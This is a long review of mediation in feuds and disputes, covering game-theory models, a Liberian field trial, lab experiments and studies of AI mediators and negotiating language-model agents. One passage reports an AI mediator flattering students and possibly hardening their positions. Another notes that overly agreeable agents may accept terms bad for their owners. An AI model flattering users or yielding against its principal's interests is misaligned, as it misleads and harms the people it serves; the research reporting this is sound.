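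If A demands 50, B always accepts. If A demands 90, B accepts half the time and fights the other half. War is worth 30 to A, so demanding 90 gets A an average of 60, and A demands 90. A mediator who asks B how much it dreads war and tells A the answer cannot prevent this. If B dreads war, it will deny this so that A demands 50 instead of 90. If the mediator keeps B's answer private, B can safely be honest, but A learns nothing and still demands 90.

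Fey and Ramsay's result differs from that of Hörner and colleagues because the hidden fact is different. In Hörner and colleagues' model, how well a war would go for a strong side depends on whether its opponent is weak, so a mediator can make use of the strong side's uncertainty. In Fey and Ramsay's model, each side knows what war is worth to itself whatever the other is like, so creating doubt about the opponent wouldn't help a mediator. Fey and Ramsay also show how the disputants can generate a random number without a mediator. Each side announces a number between 0 and 1, and they add the two and keep only the fractional part. If one side picks its number at random, the other cannot influence the result.

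A mediator can still help if he knows something the disputants have not told him. Fey and Ramsay mention Robert Gates, an American official who visited India and Pakistan in 1990 and used US intelligence and war games to show both governments what a war would bring. They also cite a study by Savun, which put the chance of success at about 40 per cent for mediators with much independent information and at 1.4 per cent for those with none. But Savun measured information by a mediator's embassies, trade and alliances in the disputing countries. These also give him something to threaten or offer, so leverage may explain the gap as much as knowledge does. When Fey and Ramsay reanalysed 688 disputes, mostly from after 1945, they found no significant effect for mediators who only passed information, although other kinds of mediation did help to end disputes.

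The Nuer chief's enquiries about the cattle of the killer's relatives gave him a little independent information, since he could go and look at the herds himself. The bereaved did not have to rely on his word for long, because he soon arrived with the animals.

### Why a peacemaker may not be believed

A mediator's knowledge is not enough if the listener has reason to think the mediator would lie. Kydd (2003), in *Which Side Are You On*, argues that this problem is worse for a neutral mediator who only wants peace than for a biased one.

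The dispute over 100 cattle shows why. Suppose the mediator has her own source on how much B would lose in a war, and it is right four times in five. If she tells A that B would fight, and A believes her, A demands 50 and there is no war. If she tells A that B would not fight, A demands 90, and there is a one in five chance that her source is wrong and war breaks out. A mediator who cares only about peace would therefore always say that B would fight. A knows this, ignores her, and demands 90 as before.

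A mediator who wants what A wants has no such motive. When her source reports that B fears war, she tells A to make the larger demand, because it is worth 78 to A on average, compared with 50 for the modest one. When her source reports that B would fight, she tells A to make the modest demand, because the larger one would then bring A only 42. A can believe her in both cases, and the risk of war falls from 50 to 10 per cent. In Kydd's own model, which allows many possible levels of cost, bias is useful only up to a point, because a mediator who cares about A's claim much more than A does would urge A on even when B was ready to fight.

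Kydd illustrates the argument with two episodes. In 1982 Alexander Haig, the American secretary of state, sent an envoy to warn the general ruling Argentina that Britain would fight for the Falkland Islands. "Why are you telling me this?" the general replied. "The British won't fight." Haig admitted that he sympathized with Britain, so he would have given that warning whether or not it was true. In 1999 Russia was friendly to Serbia, and its envoy, Victor Chernomyrdin, told the Serbian leader Slobodan Milošević to take the threat of a NATO invasion seriously. Milošević accepted NATO's terms. However, Kydd notes that another scholar doubts both that Russia still sided with Milošević and that the invasion threat mattered. NATO had also been bombing Serbia for weeks.

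Statistical evidence fits the theory but does not rule out another explanation. Kydd cites a study by Gelpi of crises from 1918 to 1988, which found that a challenger did worse when the mediator was its ally. This should happen if people believe their friends' advice to give way, but also if an ally can threaten to withdraw its support.

Among the Nuer, distant relatives with no share in the cattle were best placed to be believed. Everyone knew the chief wanted a settlement, so his opinion that the killer's kin were dangerous or would surely pay was less credible than theirs. So it helped that the bereaved heard from them as well as from him.

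*When Can Mediators Build Trust* (Kydd 2006) reaches a different conclusion about bias when the obstacle is distrust. The mediator's job is to assure one party that the other can be trusted. In a single encounter, both a mediator who cares only about cooperation and one biased toward one side fail at this. The mediator has to care about the issue itself, hold a moderate position on it, and not find conflict too harmful. Kydd also considers a mediator's wish to keep a reputation for honesty. This could matter a good deal in a village or tribe, because a man who expects to settle twenty more feuds loses more from being caught in a lie than he gains from one false assurance.

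Reputation also matters for the mediator in the model of Hörner and colleagues, who has to give up on some disputes. Kydd had already objected in his 2003 paper that the mediator in such models is a machine that deliberately allows some wars after learning enough to prevent them, which a real mediator who wanted peace would not do. Hörner and colleagues accept that the objection is serious. They find that a mediator who cannot commit himself to quitting may do no better than direct talks, and that an arbitrator in the same position is useless because nobody would agree to appear before him. But they reply that real mediators and disputants often recognise the value of being able to quit. An Ifugao go-between had a regular way to do so, by declaring a truce and then withdrawing.

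All these models assume that each side knows what it wants. Gottardi and Mezzetti (2024) drop this assumption in *Shuttle Diplomacy*. Their mediator visits each party in private, gradually helps it discover what a settlement is worth to it, and suggests terms along the way. They find that this back-and-forth always allows an efficient final settlement, which one-step mediation cannot guarantee. A grieving family may well not know in the first week how it will feel about accepting cattle in the third month. This would help explain why the Nuer chief waited and the Kosovo campaigners made repeated visits, although both practices also gave tempers time to cool.

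### Telling other people whom to shun

A mediator may matter most to people outside the dispute. Many exchanges are what game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two traders gain 2 each if both deal honestly and 1 each if both cheat. If only one cheats, he gains 3 and the other gets 0. Each gains more by cheating whatever the other does, so two people who meet only once will both cheat and gain 1 each, although they would have gained 2 each by dealing honestly.

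In 1990 Paul Milgrom, Douglass North and Barry Weingast published a model of how merchants at the medieval fairs of Champagne, in France, could have deterred cheating. A merchant met a new partner each time, so one who was cheated could seldom retaliate. The model adds a private judge who cannot seize anything. He hears complaints, awards damages, keeps a list of people who have not paid, and for a small fee tells any merchant whether a prospective partner is on it.

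With the payoffs above, suppose that a merchant has a 75 per cent chance of returning after each fair, so he can expect to attend three more. He cheats somebody, and the judge orders him to pay 2. If he refuses, later partners will see his name on the list and cheat him before he cheats them, so he will earn 1 at each fair instead of 2. Refusing costs him 3 and paying costs him 2, so he pays. Cheating then leaves him with 1, while honesty would have left him with 2, so he does not cheat. If his chance of returning is only 50 per cent, he can expect just one more fair. Refusing then costs him only 1, so he ignores the judge's order.

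Merchants also need a reason to pay for the information, since each could leave the checking to others. In the model, a merchant can bring a complaint only if he consulted the judge before the trade. Anyone who skips the fee has no redress if he is cheated, so each merchant pays it to protect himself.

Gillian Hadfield and Barry Weingast gave a more general version in a 2012 paper on what makes an order legal. A seller deals with two buyers, and only the threat of losing both would keep him honest. Each buyer has his own idea of what counts as cheating, so they tend to boycott the seller on different occasions. To boycott him together, they need somebody to declare publicly which acts are wrongful. This classification has to be clear, stable and general enough for each buyer to expect it to protect him too. The buyers do all the enforcing, so the person who declares the wrong needs no force.

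Shunning people can itself go wrong. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of ways to get language models to cooperate, explains that reputation can sustain cooperation when players can see enough of one another's past and expect to play again. But some players will avoid the burden of punishing cheats, and to catch them people need to know whom a man refused to cooperate with and what that person had done before. Researchers disagree about how much of this history is necessary, and human behaviour seems to follow simpler rules. A ruling condenses the history into a single fact by identifying who cheated and who was right to refuse him.

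The black flag of the Sinai Bedouin works much like the list at the fairs, and a judge of honour can say whether the accusation is just. Both sanctions depend on an audience whose good opinion the offender will need again. The Mentawai payments, which no outsider enforced, need another explanation.

### Handing over the move

So far the mediator has only talked. Monderer and Tennenholtz (2006, with a fuller treatment in 2009) study a mediator that can move for players who choose to delegate to it. It follows a plan fixed in advance and cannot stop players from making their own moves. In Tewolde and colleagues' version, all players know the plan before deciding whether to delegate.

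In the prisoner's dilemma above, one such plan is to cooperate for both players if both delegate and to defect for the one who delegates if only one does. Each player now has three options, with these payoffs:

| Your choice | Other cooperates | Other defects | Other delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Defect | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Delegate | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Delegating is never worse than defecting, and it is better if the other player delegates too. Mutual delegation is an equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing only his own choice. Each player gets 2 when both delegate, and a player who defected instead would get 1.

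Mutual defection is also still an equilibrium. If the other player is certain to defect, you get 1 whether you defect or delegate, so you have no reason to switch. But this equilibrium is fragile. If you think there is a one in ten chance that the other player will delegate rather than defect, delegating brings you 1.1 on average and defecting brings 1. Even a small chance makes delegating the better choice for each player, because a player who delegates alone does exactly as well as if he had defected.

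A family that offers peace to an enemy risks having the enemy exploit or mock the offer. With this kind of mediator, the offer takes effect only if the enemy has made one too. If the mediator also keeps quiet about who delegated, a side whose offer is rejected never has to admit making it.

The mediator's plan has to depend on who delegates. If it cooperated on behalf of anyone who delegated, a lone delegate would get 0 against a defector, so a careful player would not delegate. Players can make conditional promises without a mediator, but such promises can be circular. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* gives the example of two shops that each promise to undercut the other by $50, which no pair of prices can satisfy. If two players in the prisoner's dilemma each promise to match the other, they could keep their promises by both cooperating or by both defecting. The mediator avoids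 this circularity because its plan depends on who has delegated, which is settled before it moves.

Tewolde and colleagues state a general theorem that covers this case. If every player in a game would prefer some combination of moves to an existing equilibrium, a suitable mediator can make that combination an equilibrium too. The mediator plays the better combination if everyone delegates to it. Otherwise, it plays the old equilibrium moves for those who did delegate, so anyone who stays out gains nothing. The theorem does not guarantee that players will reach the better outcome. Tewolde and colleagues also tested the mediator on language models.

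Larger groups need a stricter plan. In a three-player game from the same study, each player gets 1.5 if all cooperate and 1 if all defect, while a lone defector gets 2 and leaves the others with 1 each. If the mediator cooperates whenever at least two players delegate, the third does best to stay out and defect for 2. If the mediator cooperates only when all three delegate, a player who stays out gets 1, so he does better to join. But then one stubborn or careless player returns everyone to defection. Kin groups had the same problem whenever one armed relative did not consider himself bound by a settlement.

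Monderer and Tennenholtz studied a related danger, that several players might leave the arrangement together and do better as a group. They show that mediators can make good outcomes safe against such coalitions in a wide range of games, including many where no outcome would be safe without a mediator. How much a mediator can do also depends on the information it has. *Routing Mediators*, by Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz, compares the power of mediators that have different information.

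A delegated mediator differs from a leopard-skin chief because a player who has delegated can no longer change his mind, although nobody is forced to delegate. That makes delegation closer to a Pashtun deposit than to an argument in a cattle byre. It works only if the players trust the mediator to follow the plan and can actually give it control of their moves. The killer's kin did something like this when they gave their cattle to the chief to deliver. The bereaved family could not hand over its part in the same way, because a brother who accepted the cattle could still take revenge.

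## Experiments on mediation between people

To find out whether mediators change what two sides do, researchers have to assign them at random, which avoids selection bias. Nobody has done this with blood feuds. The experiments below involved disputes over farmland, loans, a prize in a laboratory game, a basketball jersey or household chores. None involved a killing to settle, armed kin groups, or an audience before which someone's honour was at stake. These experiments can still test whether a third party, or training in how to act as one, helps people tell the truth, control their anger and agree on terms.

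### Teaching Liberian villagers to mediate

In 2009 the UN refugee agency and a Liberian organisation, the Justice and Peace Commission, began teaching rural Liberians to negotiate and to mediate between their neighbours. *How to Promote Order and Property Rights under Weak Rule of Law?* (Blattman, Hartman and Blair, 2014) reports a randomised trial of this training. Two civil wars between 1989 and 2003 had displaced most of the population, and courts and police hardly reached beyond the main towns. The fighting had also destroyed many land records, and boundaries were poorly marked, so several people might claim the same field (J-PAL's summary of the trial, *Preserving Peace in Rural Liberia through Alternative Dispute Resolution Trainings*). About half of the land disputes in the trial's communities involved threats, damage or violence. Most of this was trampled crops and fist fights, though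 reprisals sometimes escalated.

Chiefs, elders, religious leaders, family heads and district officials already claimed responsibility for settling the villagers' land disputes. In a fuller draft from March 2013, Blattman and colleagues report that in 35 per cent of cases the disputants first went to different authorities. When two villages quarrelled over land under a new palm oil plantation, traditional leaders, a district official and a court gave conflicting decisions. Neither village obeyed any of them, and armed men from each side attacked the other. This fits the coordination explanation, since two sides can learn what to expect from a third party only if they listen to the same one.

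County officials nominated 246 communities of between 100 and 5,000 people. The researchers drew 116 of them at random for the training and randomised the order in which they would receive it. Money ran out before the last 30 communities could be trained, so they joined the comparison group, which left 86 assigned to training and 160 without it. In each trained community, a pair of facilitators taught about 15 per cent of the adults, more than 12,000 people across all the communities. Groups of about 35 met for eight days spread over two months. They practised listening, managing anger, looking for terms that let both sides save face, and intervening in their neighbours' quarrels. The facilitators told people to avoid the courts, and they seldom mediated disputes themselves.

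The trial therefore compares communities where many people had learned to mediate with communities that had only their usual mediators. It did not assign mediators to some disputes and withhold them from others.

*Engineering Informal Institutions*, a working paper by Hartman, Blair and Blattman (2018), reports the results of two surveys of residents, the first on average about 11 months after a community's training and the second after about three years. In the table, "reliable" means that chance alone would produce a difference that large less than one time in twenty.

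| Land disputes | Untrained communities, year 1 | Effect of training, year 1 | Untrained communities, year 3 | Effect of training, year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residents with a serious dispute in the past year | 22.1% | +0.3 points | 8.7% | +0.8 points |
| Residents with an unresolved dispute | 7.0% | −2.0 points (reliable) | 2.4% | +0.2 points |
| Disputes that ended in a resolution | 68.4% | +7.2 points (reliable) | 66.8% | −2.4 points |
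| Disputes with threats, property destruction or violence | 55.4% | −2.4 points | 47.6% | −19.3 points (reliable) |
| Disputes with physical violence | 34.9% | −2.2 points | 20.2% | −5.7 points |

Training never made disputes less common. Trained and untrained communities had about the same number of disputes, so it is fair to compare how those disputes went.

After one year, trained communities had settled more of their land disputes. Roughly half of the gain came from people who had lost a house or land during the war. The share of them with an unresolved dispute fell by about 7 percentage points, compared with about 1 point for everyone else. This is what one would expect if both families in an old quarrel had wanted to end it but neither had known how to begin. Training had no reliable effect on disputes over money.

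By the third year, trained communities no longer had an advantage in settling disputes, perhaps because they had cleared the backlog in the first year. But their disputes had become much less hostile. About 28 per cent of land disputes in trained communities involved threats, damage or violence, compared with 48 per cent in untrained ones. When quarrels over money and between individuals are included, the shares were about 26 per cent and 33 per cent.

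The effect on violence warrants some caution because it appeared only in the third year, and the third-year figures for land cover just 353 disputes. Physical violence on its own did not fall reliably. However, threats, damage and violence all moved in the same direction, which supports the effect. The researchers also randomly assigned some of the trained communities 30 to 40 per cent more workshops, and after three years those communities reported even less hostility than the other trained communities.

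### Did mediation bring the peace?

Random assignment rules out the possibility that peaceful communities chose the training. The workshops taught mediation, negotiation and self-control together, so the experiment doesn't show which part worked.

Some of the first-year evidence points to mediation. Blattman and colleagues assessed whether the training also helped people who had not attended. If a fifth of adults attended and disputes arose at random, 36 per cent of disputes would involve at least one trained person (1 − 0.8 × 0.8). Unresolved disputes fell by 29 per cent. If training had helped only in disputes involving a trained person, it would have had to settle four out of five of those that would otherwise have stayed open. That seems too much to expect from eight days of workshops, so untrained pairs probably benefited too. A trained neighbour may have mediated for them, or they may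 have copied what they saw others do.

Interviews with 52 people in 20 communities also suggest that mediation changed. Before the training, and in untrained communities, people described taking a case to a powerful man who decided it and imposed a fine. One said that if you refused to pay, "they'll carry you to the town chief." After the training, several people described mediating disputes themselves, including a woman who had settled a quarrel over livestock between two neighbours. Some described keeping disputants talking until both were satisfied, so that nobody would need to enforce the result. The sample was small and informal, and a few interviewees seemed to be repeating the workshop's phrases.

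The third-year survey covered seven kinds of norms and skills, and only managing emotions and avoiding violence improved reliably. Support for mediation was slightly weaker in trained communities than elsewhere, though this could easily be chance. Hartman and colleagues warn that with seven measures, one may look reliable by luck. Still, the lasting fall in hostility seems to have come mostly from people controlling their own tempers. The trial therefore gives moderate evidence that mediators caused peace in the first year and little evidence that they did in the third.

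Another weakness is that all the results come from what people told interviewers. Workshops that condemn threats and crop-trampling may teach people not to admit to them. The researchers reply that trained communities also reported more of some things the training discouraged, such as trial by ordeal. But those reports came from town leaders, while the reports of disputes came from ordinary residents describing their own, which weakens the reply. Their other argument is stronger. Trained people did not repeat the workshops' lessons about empathy or keeping to agreements, and it would be odd if they had learned to give the approved answer only about violence and were still giving it three years later.

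### Witch hunts, the young and people without connections

Other kinds of conflict also increased in the first year. Trials by ordeal and witch killings occurred in 1.9 per cent of untrained communities (about three), and the rate in trained communities was 5.6 percentage points higher. Blattman and colleagues suspect that encouraging people to settle matters outside the courts also encouraged illegal punishment. Disputes between youths and elders rose too, as did peaceful protests. The most heated arguments in the workshops were about whether young people had equal rights in a dispute with their elders, and some people who had kept quiet may have decided to complain.

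These effects are all uncertain, because the events are rare and a few communities can change the result. The 2013 draft treats the rise in disagreements as a more reliable finding than the rise in ordeals, but the abstract of the 2014 article reverses this. By the third year, witch hunts were, if anything, rarer in trained communities. Violent strikes and protests were more common, though this may be chance.

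The effect on weaker residents matters more for judging mediation. After three years, people in trained communities felt less secure in their land. The decline was among people not related to the town chief, while the chief's relatives felt as secure as before. Hartman and colleagues had intended to compare these groups but did not specify the comparisons in advance, so the result is only suggestive. It resembles what happened to weak families among the Nuer, the Bedouin and the Pashtuns. A campaign that steers people away from courts, even bad ones, leaves them to bargain with neighbours who may have more influence, and mediation does not reduce that advantage.

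The programme cost $1.2 million. Hartman and colleagues estimate that it prevented about 1,270 acts of property destruction or violence over three years, at roughly $946 per act, more than twice the average Liberian's annual income. They think radio or schools might spread the same skills more cheaply.

### A mediator in the laboratory

While the Liberian workshops taught many skills at once, *Mediating Conflict in the Lab* (Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila, 2020) tested a single claim by Hörner and colleagues, that a mediator can bring more peace just by keeping secrets. Two participants divided a prize under rules much like those in their model. If a strong player fought a weak one, the strong player took whatever the fight had not destroyed.

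In one version, the players sent each other messages about their strength and then made demands. In the other, they sent the messages confidentially to a computer mediator, which followed the theoretically best plan. The researchers had announced this plan to everyone.

Players were more honest with the mediator than with each other, and in particular more willing to admit they were weak, but peace was no more frequent.

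Casella and colleagues give three reasons. The same mediation plan allows several stable patterns of behaviour, and the most peaceful is only one of them. That pattern also breaks down if people lie even a little. And many ways of playing reduce each player's payoff only slightly but produce a lot of fighting.

The earlier example of 100 cattle shows how the last two reasons combine. If everyone tells the mediator the truth, a strong side offered 50 is exactly as well off accepting as fighting. Suppose instead that one weak side in ten claims to be strong. A strong side offered 50 should then think it slightly more likely that its opponent is weak. Fighting becomes worth about 50.2 cattle to it, slightly more than the offer, so it refuses. If every strong side does the same, war breaks out in about 32 per cent of disputes instead of 10, which is far worse than the 13 per cent under honest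 direct talks.

Real players refused less often than they should have by strict calculation, but often enough to cancel the mediator's advantage. Casella and colleagues know of only one other experiment, by Blume and colleagues, that tested a mediator designed from theory. In that simpler game, where only one player had private information, the mediator increased honesty and moderately raised the players' earnings.

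The result is evidence against only one subtle method of mediation. A Nuer chief did not need a finely balanced plan, because custom had already set the compensation and given the bereaved a recognised moment to give way. The players in the laboratory game had no such customs to rely on.

### AI mediators with human disputants

*AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026) compared an AI mediator with a human novice and with no mediator. The study recruited 164 Americans online to play a seller whose customer says he received the wrong basketball jersey. The seller and customer have left bad reviews of each other, and they argue in writing over a refund, the reviews and apologies. Sellers divided 100 points among these issues by how much they cared about each, and earned a bonus for getting what they wanted. An AI always played the customer, so only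 one side of each dispute was a real person.

Another 50 recruits served as the human mediators. Both kinds of mediator received almost the same instructions and could see each side's priorities, which real disputants often hide.

| | No mediator | Human novice | AI mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disputes | 59 | 50 | 55 |
| Ended without agreement | 54.2% | 58.0% | 47.3% |

These differences are small enough to be chance, so there is no clear evidence that either kind of mediator helped people settle. The AI did reduce the negative emotion in sellers' messages, from 0.24 before it spoke to 0.18 afterwards on a scale from 0 to 1, while the human mediators produced no reliable fall. Another AI model scored the emotions. Its scores agreed moderately with those of human raters for anger, but hardly at all for fear and sadness, which are also part of the measure.

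Hale and Gratch also measured joint gains, the total points the two sides earned. The AI appeared to do better than the novices when the two sides cared about different things and could trade, for instance a refund for the removal of a review. This result just missed the conventional threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056, against 0.05), so it should be treated as a lead for further work. One plausible cause is that the AI suggested a trade at 38 per cent of its opportunities and the novices at 7 per cent. Novices typically said that both sides had to compromise, whereas the AI offered two specific deals. Trained mediators would probably do this too, but the study did not include any.

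Hale and Gratch mention an earlier study in which a human mediated between two human disputants. Mediators who happened to behave as a language model would have recommended got better outcomes. The study did not assign the mediators' behaviour at random, so those mediators may have had easier disputes.

An AI can also prepare each side before they meet, as the Nuer chief did when he visited the two families separately. Bergen and Kraus (2026) tested this in two small studies in *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*. In the first, 38 students imagined a quarrel with two roommates over chores, quiet hours and guests. Twenty of them talked to an AI for eight to ten minutes and 18 to a professional mediator. Afterward, both groups trusted their mediator more and were more confident of a good outcome. The AI also guessed the students' priorities more accurately than the professionals did.

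In 37 per cent of its messages, the AI told the student that he was right or doing well, compared with 19 per cent for the professionals. Students who talked to the AI then rated the disputed issues as slightly more important than before, while those who talked to a professional rated them as less important. The AI may have made its students more stubborn by agreeing with them. By contrast, a Nuer family's chief and its own distant relatives urged it to accept the cattle.

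For the second study, with 22 students, Bergen and Kraus told the AI to question vague answers and ask what the roommates might think. The share of its messages that were affirming dropped to 17 per cent. The students still gained confidence in their ability to negotiate, but their trust in the mediator no longer rose reliably, perhaps because people trust a mediator less when it disagrees with them. No student went on to negotiate with a roommate, so neither study could test whether the preparation led to better agreements.

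## Mediation between AI agents: experiments and design

The AI mediators in the jersey and roommate studies worked with people. When the disputants are also AI agents, researchers can run the same dispute repeatedly, with and without a mediator, which nobody can do with a feud. They have tried mediators that make moves for the agents and mediators that mostly talk, and the results differ considerably.

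### A mediator that makes the move

In theory, a delegated mediator can make cooperation stable between selfish players. Tewolde and colleagues tested whether six language models would use one: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Flash with and without step-by-step reasoning, the older GPT-4o, and Qwen3-30B, a smaller model that anyone can download. They told each model to earn as many points as it could for itself, and matched every model with every other.

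The models played four games in which each player gains by taking advantage of the others but all do better if everyone cooperates. Two were the prisoner's dilemma and the three-player game described earlier. In the third, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, each seller gets that amount. Otherwise, the seller who named the lower price gets that price plus 2, and the other gets the lower price minus 2. Both would like to charge 5, but each gains by slightly undercutting the other, which drives the price down to 2. In the fourth game, an investor decides whether to put more money into a partner's business, while the partner decides whether to share the returns.

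Without a mediator, the newer models defected almost every time, and only GPT-4o often cooperated. In the mediation version, each player first proposed a mediator by specifying the move the mediator would make for its delegators, depending on how many players delegated. The players voted for every proposal they approved of, and the proposal with the most votes won. Each player then either delegated to the winning mediator or made its own move.

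Tewolde and colleagues compared this with three other arrangements. The models could play the same partner repeatedly, play changing partners whose records they could see, or sign a contract that attached payments to particular moves. In the table, 0 is the score when everyone defects and 1 when everyone cooperates.

| Arrangement | Average score | After selection for higher scores |
|---|---|---|
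| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Same partner, repeated play | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Changing partners, with each partner's recent record | 0.32 | Not calculated |
| Changing partners, with the records of past partners as well | 0.23 | Not calculated |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The last column simulates a population in which users keep switching to the models that earn more. Without any arrangement, this selection made outcomes slightly worse, because the more cooperative models earned less and users dropped them.

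The average for mediation combines very different results. Four models scored between 0.76 and 0.87, but Qwen scored 0.58 and GPT-4o only 0.24. These two did not delegate consistently, even to the mediator that had won the vote. In some cases GPT-4o recognised in its written reasoning that one move was best whatever the others did, yet submitted a random mixture of moves to "stay unpredictable". Unpredictability is useful in rock-paper-scissors, but it lowers a player's score here. With the mediator described earlier for the prisoner's dilemma, a player whose partner delegates gets 2 by delegating too, but an average of 1 by choosing at random among the three options.

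Some of the proposed mediators were also badly designed. In the prisoner's dilemma and the investment game, 80 to 89 per cent of the proposals made it stable for everyone to delegate. The share was about 22 percentage points lower in the other two games. On the same scale, the scores with a mediator come to 0.83 in the prisoner's dilemma, 0.81 in the investment game, 0.67 in the pricing game and 0.47 in the three-player game. The low three-player score fits the theory, since one player who stays out can return everyone to defection.

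After selection removed the models that delegated badly, the rest cooperated fully. But repeated play with the same partner worked almost as well without a third party. A mediator may therefore add little for capable agents that expect to keep dealing with each other, and more for agents that meet only once.

This mediator binds whoever delegates to it, which a leopard-skin chief could not do. The experiment also guaranteed that the mediator would follow its published plan. Tewolde and colleagues explain that talking beforehand, or having a third party recommend moves, cannot solve these games, because defecting still gives a player a higher score regardless of what anyone has said. The score of 0.70 is therefore not evidence that a mediator who can only talk would succeed.

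A feud that both families would like to end may be more like the stag hunt, another game the models played, in which each player prefers to cooperate if the other does. With no arrangement, the models averaged 3.67 points out of a possible 5, and GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 regularly failed to reach the better outcome. By the coordination argument, a mediator who recommended cooperation in front of both players might be enough, but the experiment did not test this.

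### AI mediators that mostly talk

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research*, gave an AI mediator 330 real civil disputes from a database of China's Supreme People's Court, with other AI agents playing the parties. The mediator received the facts of each case, proposed a solution and discussed it with the parties for up to five rounds. In 82 per cent of cases, every party accepted the final proposal. Success depended heavily on how the researchers told the parties to behave.

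| Instruction | Success if one party follows it | Success if all parties follow it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 82% |
| Compromise | 95% | 99% |
| Collaborate | 93% | 99% |
| Put the other side's interests first | 88% | 97% |
| Avoid conflict | 54% | 37% |
| Compete | 29% | 11% |

A single competing party cut the rate from 82 to 29 per cent. This fits Evans-Pritchard's remark that a chief could succeed only if both sides wanted to settle. The cause of the dispute mattered too. When Chen and colleagues rewrote the cases to stress misconduct such as deception, 36 per cent succeeded, compared with 68 per cent when they stressed outside events such as natural disasters.

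Parties told to put the other side first almost always accepted the result but were less satisfied than parties told to compromise. Chen and colleagues call this surface-level consensus. The satisfaction scores are not very reliable, because legal experts who rated a sample of the cases agreed poorly with the AI's ratings and with one another. Still, an agent trained to be agreeable could plausibly accept terms that are bad for its owner, and its acceptance would raise the mediator's success rate.

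All of these figures come from runs with a mediator, so they show how much the parties' attitudes mattered but not what the mediator contributed. In *SoCRATES*, Yun, Park and colleagues (2026) ran each dispute both with and without a mediator. They had AI agents search the web for real conflicts and turn them into 40 scenarios, from business contracts to international disputes. They kept a scenario only if it ended in deadlock three times in a row without a mediator, so that mediators would not be credited with settling disputes the parties could easily settle themselves.

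They then tested eight models as mediators. One of them, DeepSeek-V3.2, also played the disputants in every run. They measured the share of the remaining disagreement that the mediator removes. For example, if the parties reach 0.4 on a 0-to-1 agreement scale without a mediator and 0.6 with one, the mediator has closed a third of the gap (0.2 out of 0.6).

The best mediator, GPT-5.4-mini, closed 34.4 per cent of the gap on average, and the worst closed 15.7 per cent. On average, mediators closed 41.3 per cent of the gap in disputes over sales, 24.5 per cent in disputes between businesses and 16.6 per cent in disputes within an organisation. When the researchers told the parties to compete, every mediator did worse, by between 19 and 64 percentage points.

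Intervening quickly did not help much. The two models that reacted fastest when agreement fell were among the least effective, because they interrupted often without changing anything. Early interventions worked better in heated or competitive disputes, while later ones worked better in disputes with three parties or a long history, perhaps because there was more to summarise.

The best mediator closed only a third of the gap, but the eight models were all small, lightweight or open ones, so this is not an upper limit on what the largest models can do. Each scenario was chosen because three runs of it had failed. If one of those runs also served as the comparison, the mediators would look slightly more effective than they were, because a dispute chosen for its bad runs will tend to go better the next time anyway. The measure also covers only agreement, and no party had to deliver anything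 afterwards.

The mediators in this test also could not hold private meetings, one of the main tools of human mediators. They saw only the public conversation. The Nuer chief visited the two families separately, and the mediator in the model by Hörner and colleagues prevents wars only because the parties tell it things in private. Private meetings might improve the results, at least where each side has something to hide.

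Both studies use AI disputants as substitutes for people, which is less of a drawback when the question is about agents. However, these agents were playing roles and had nothing of their own to lose.

Poudel, Ramachandran and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Workflows for Resolving Conflict Over Shared Resources*, simulated an electricity network in which one agent tried to keep costs down by using batteries while another tried to keep the batteries full for emergencies. Both ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The agents either talked directly, went through a mediator agent that proposed compromises, or left the decision to a fixed formula. Over 20 trials, all three methods led to nearly the same settings on average.

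In the one trial plotted for each method, direct talks reached agreement in 5 rounds and mediated talks in 9. Under the formula, the agents had not agreed after 10 rounds because the agent guarding the reserves refused to switch from charging the batteries to discharging them. The system then imposed the formula's last proposal. One trial per method is too few to conclude that mediation is slower. But the averages suggest that a mediator adds little when both agents have already been told to compromise and neither can walk away.

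Evidence from online quarrels is weaker. Li, Alnaibari and colleagues (2025), in *From Moderation to Mediation*, had models write calming messages for hostile Reddit threads and used a small model to simulate the users' replies. They report less toxic language, but their results table compares mediators only with one another, not with threads that had no mediator. The replies were about equally argumentative with every mediator.

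### Dispute procedures in agent commerce

The people who build payment systems for agents have mostly tried to solve the problem by controlling the money. In *Agentic Settlement Protocol*, Mohammadkhani, Khekade and Kakkad (2026) point out that agents can already pay instantly and irreversibly for small services such as access to data, but that such payments suit ordinary commerce badly. Their protocol holds the buyer's money for a limited time while the seller fulfils the order, then pays the seller or refunds the buyer. Their main example is travel bookings. All three authors work for XDC AI, a company in the agent payments business.

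*Quantifying Trust* (2026) proposes a fuller arrangement called ARS, which holds the fee, requires collateral, and sets rules for filing claims, deciding them and reimbursing losses. It would work alongside AP2, a protocol that proves a user authorised an agent's purchase. Sources conflict on whether AP2 supports holding money. *Quantifying Trust* says AP2's authorisation records define no way to hold money or resolve disputes, while *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in agent commerce, lists AP2 among the protocols that support holding money until both sides confirm.

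*The Agent Economy* (2026) goes further and argues that agents cannot rely on courts at all, because nobody can sue an agent and the worst it faces for breaking a contract is termination. The paper proposes using smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that hold the money and pay out automatically when their conditions are met. This can work when a seller can prove by computation that it has done a computing job, but it works less well for a late delivery or a defective product, which somebody has to judge.

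That judge can be dishonest. Some systems use an agent to check the goods before the money moves, and *SoK* describes how a seller could bribe this agent, flood the pool of checkers with its own copies, or secretly own the checker. *TessIndex* (2026), a system for identifying agents, uses stored records of the agents' actions as evidence for refunds, which helps only if the losing side could not alter the records.

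AI agents have also proposed such schemes. *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (2026), a study of a social network for AI agents, reproduces a post of 7 February 2026 in which an agent announced "the first complete legal system for autonomous AI agents". Neutral arbitrators would put up collateral and divide the money between the disputants. The post contains no evidence that anyone used the system.

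These systems back arbitration with property, much like the Pashtun judges who took rifles and carpets as deposits. They focus more on deciding who gets the money in a dispute than on helping the two sides agree.

### What could carry over from human settlements

The experiments tested mediators as a whole and did not add or remove the features that seem to have mattered in feuds. The counterparts in the table, and the explanations after it of why they might fail, are therefore inferences from the human record.

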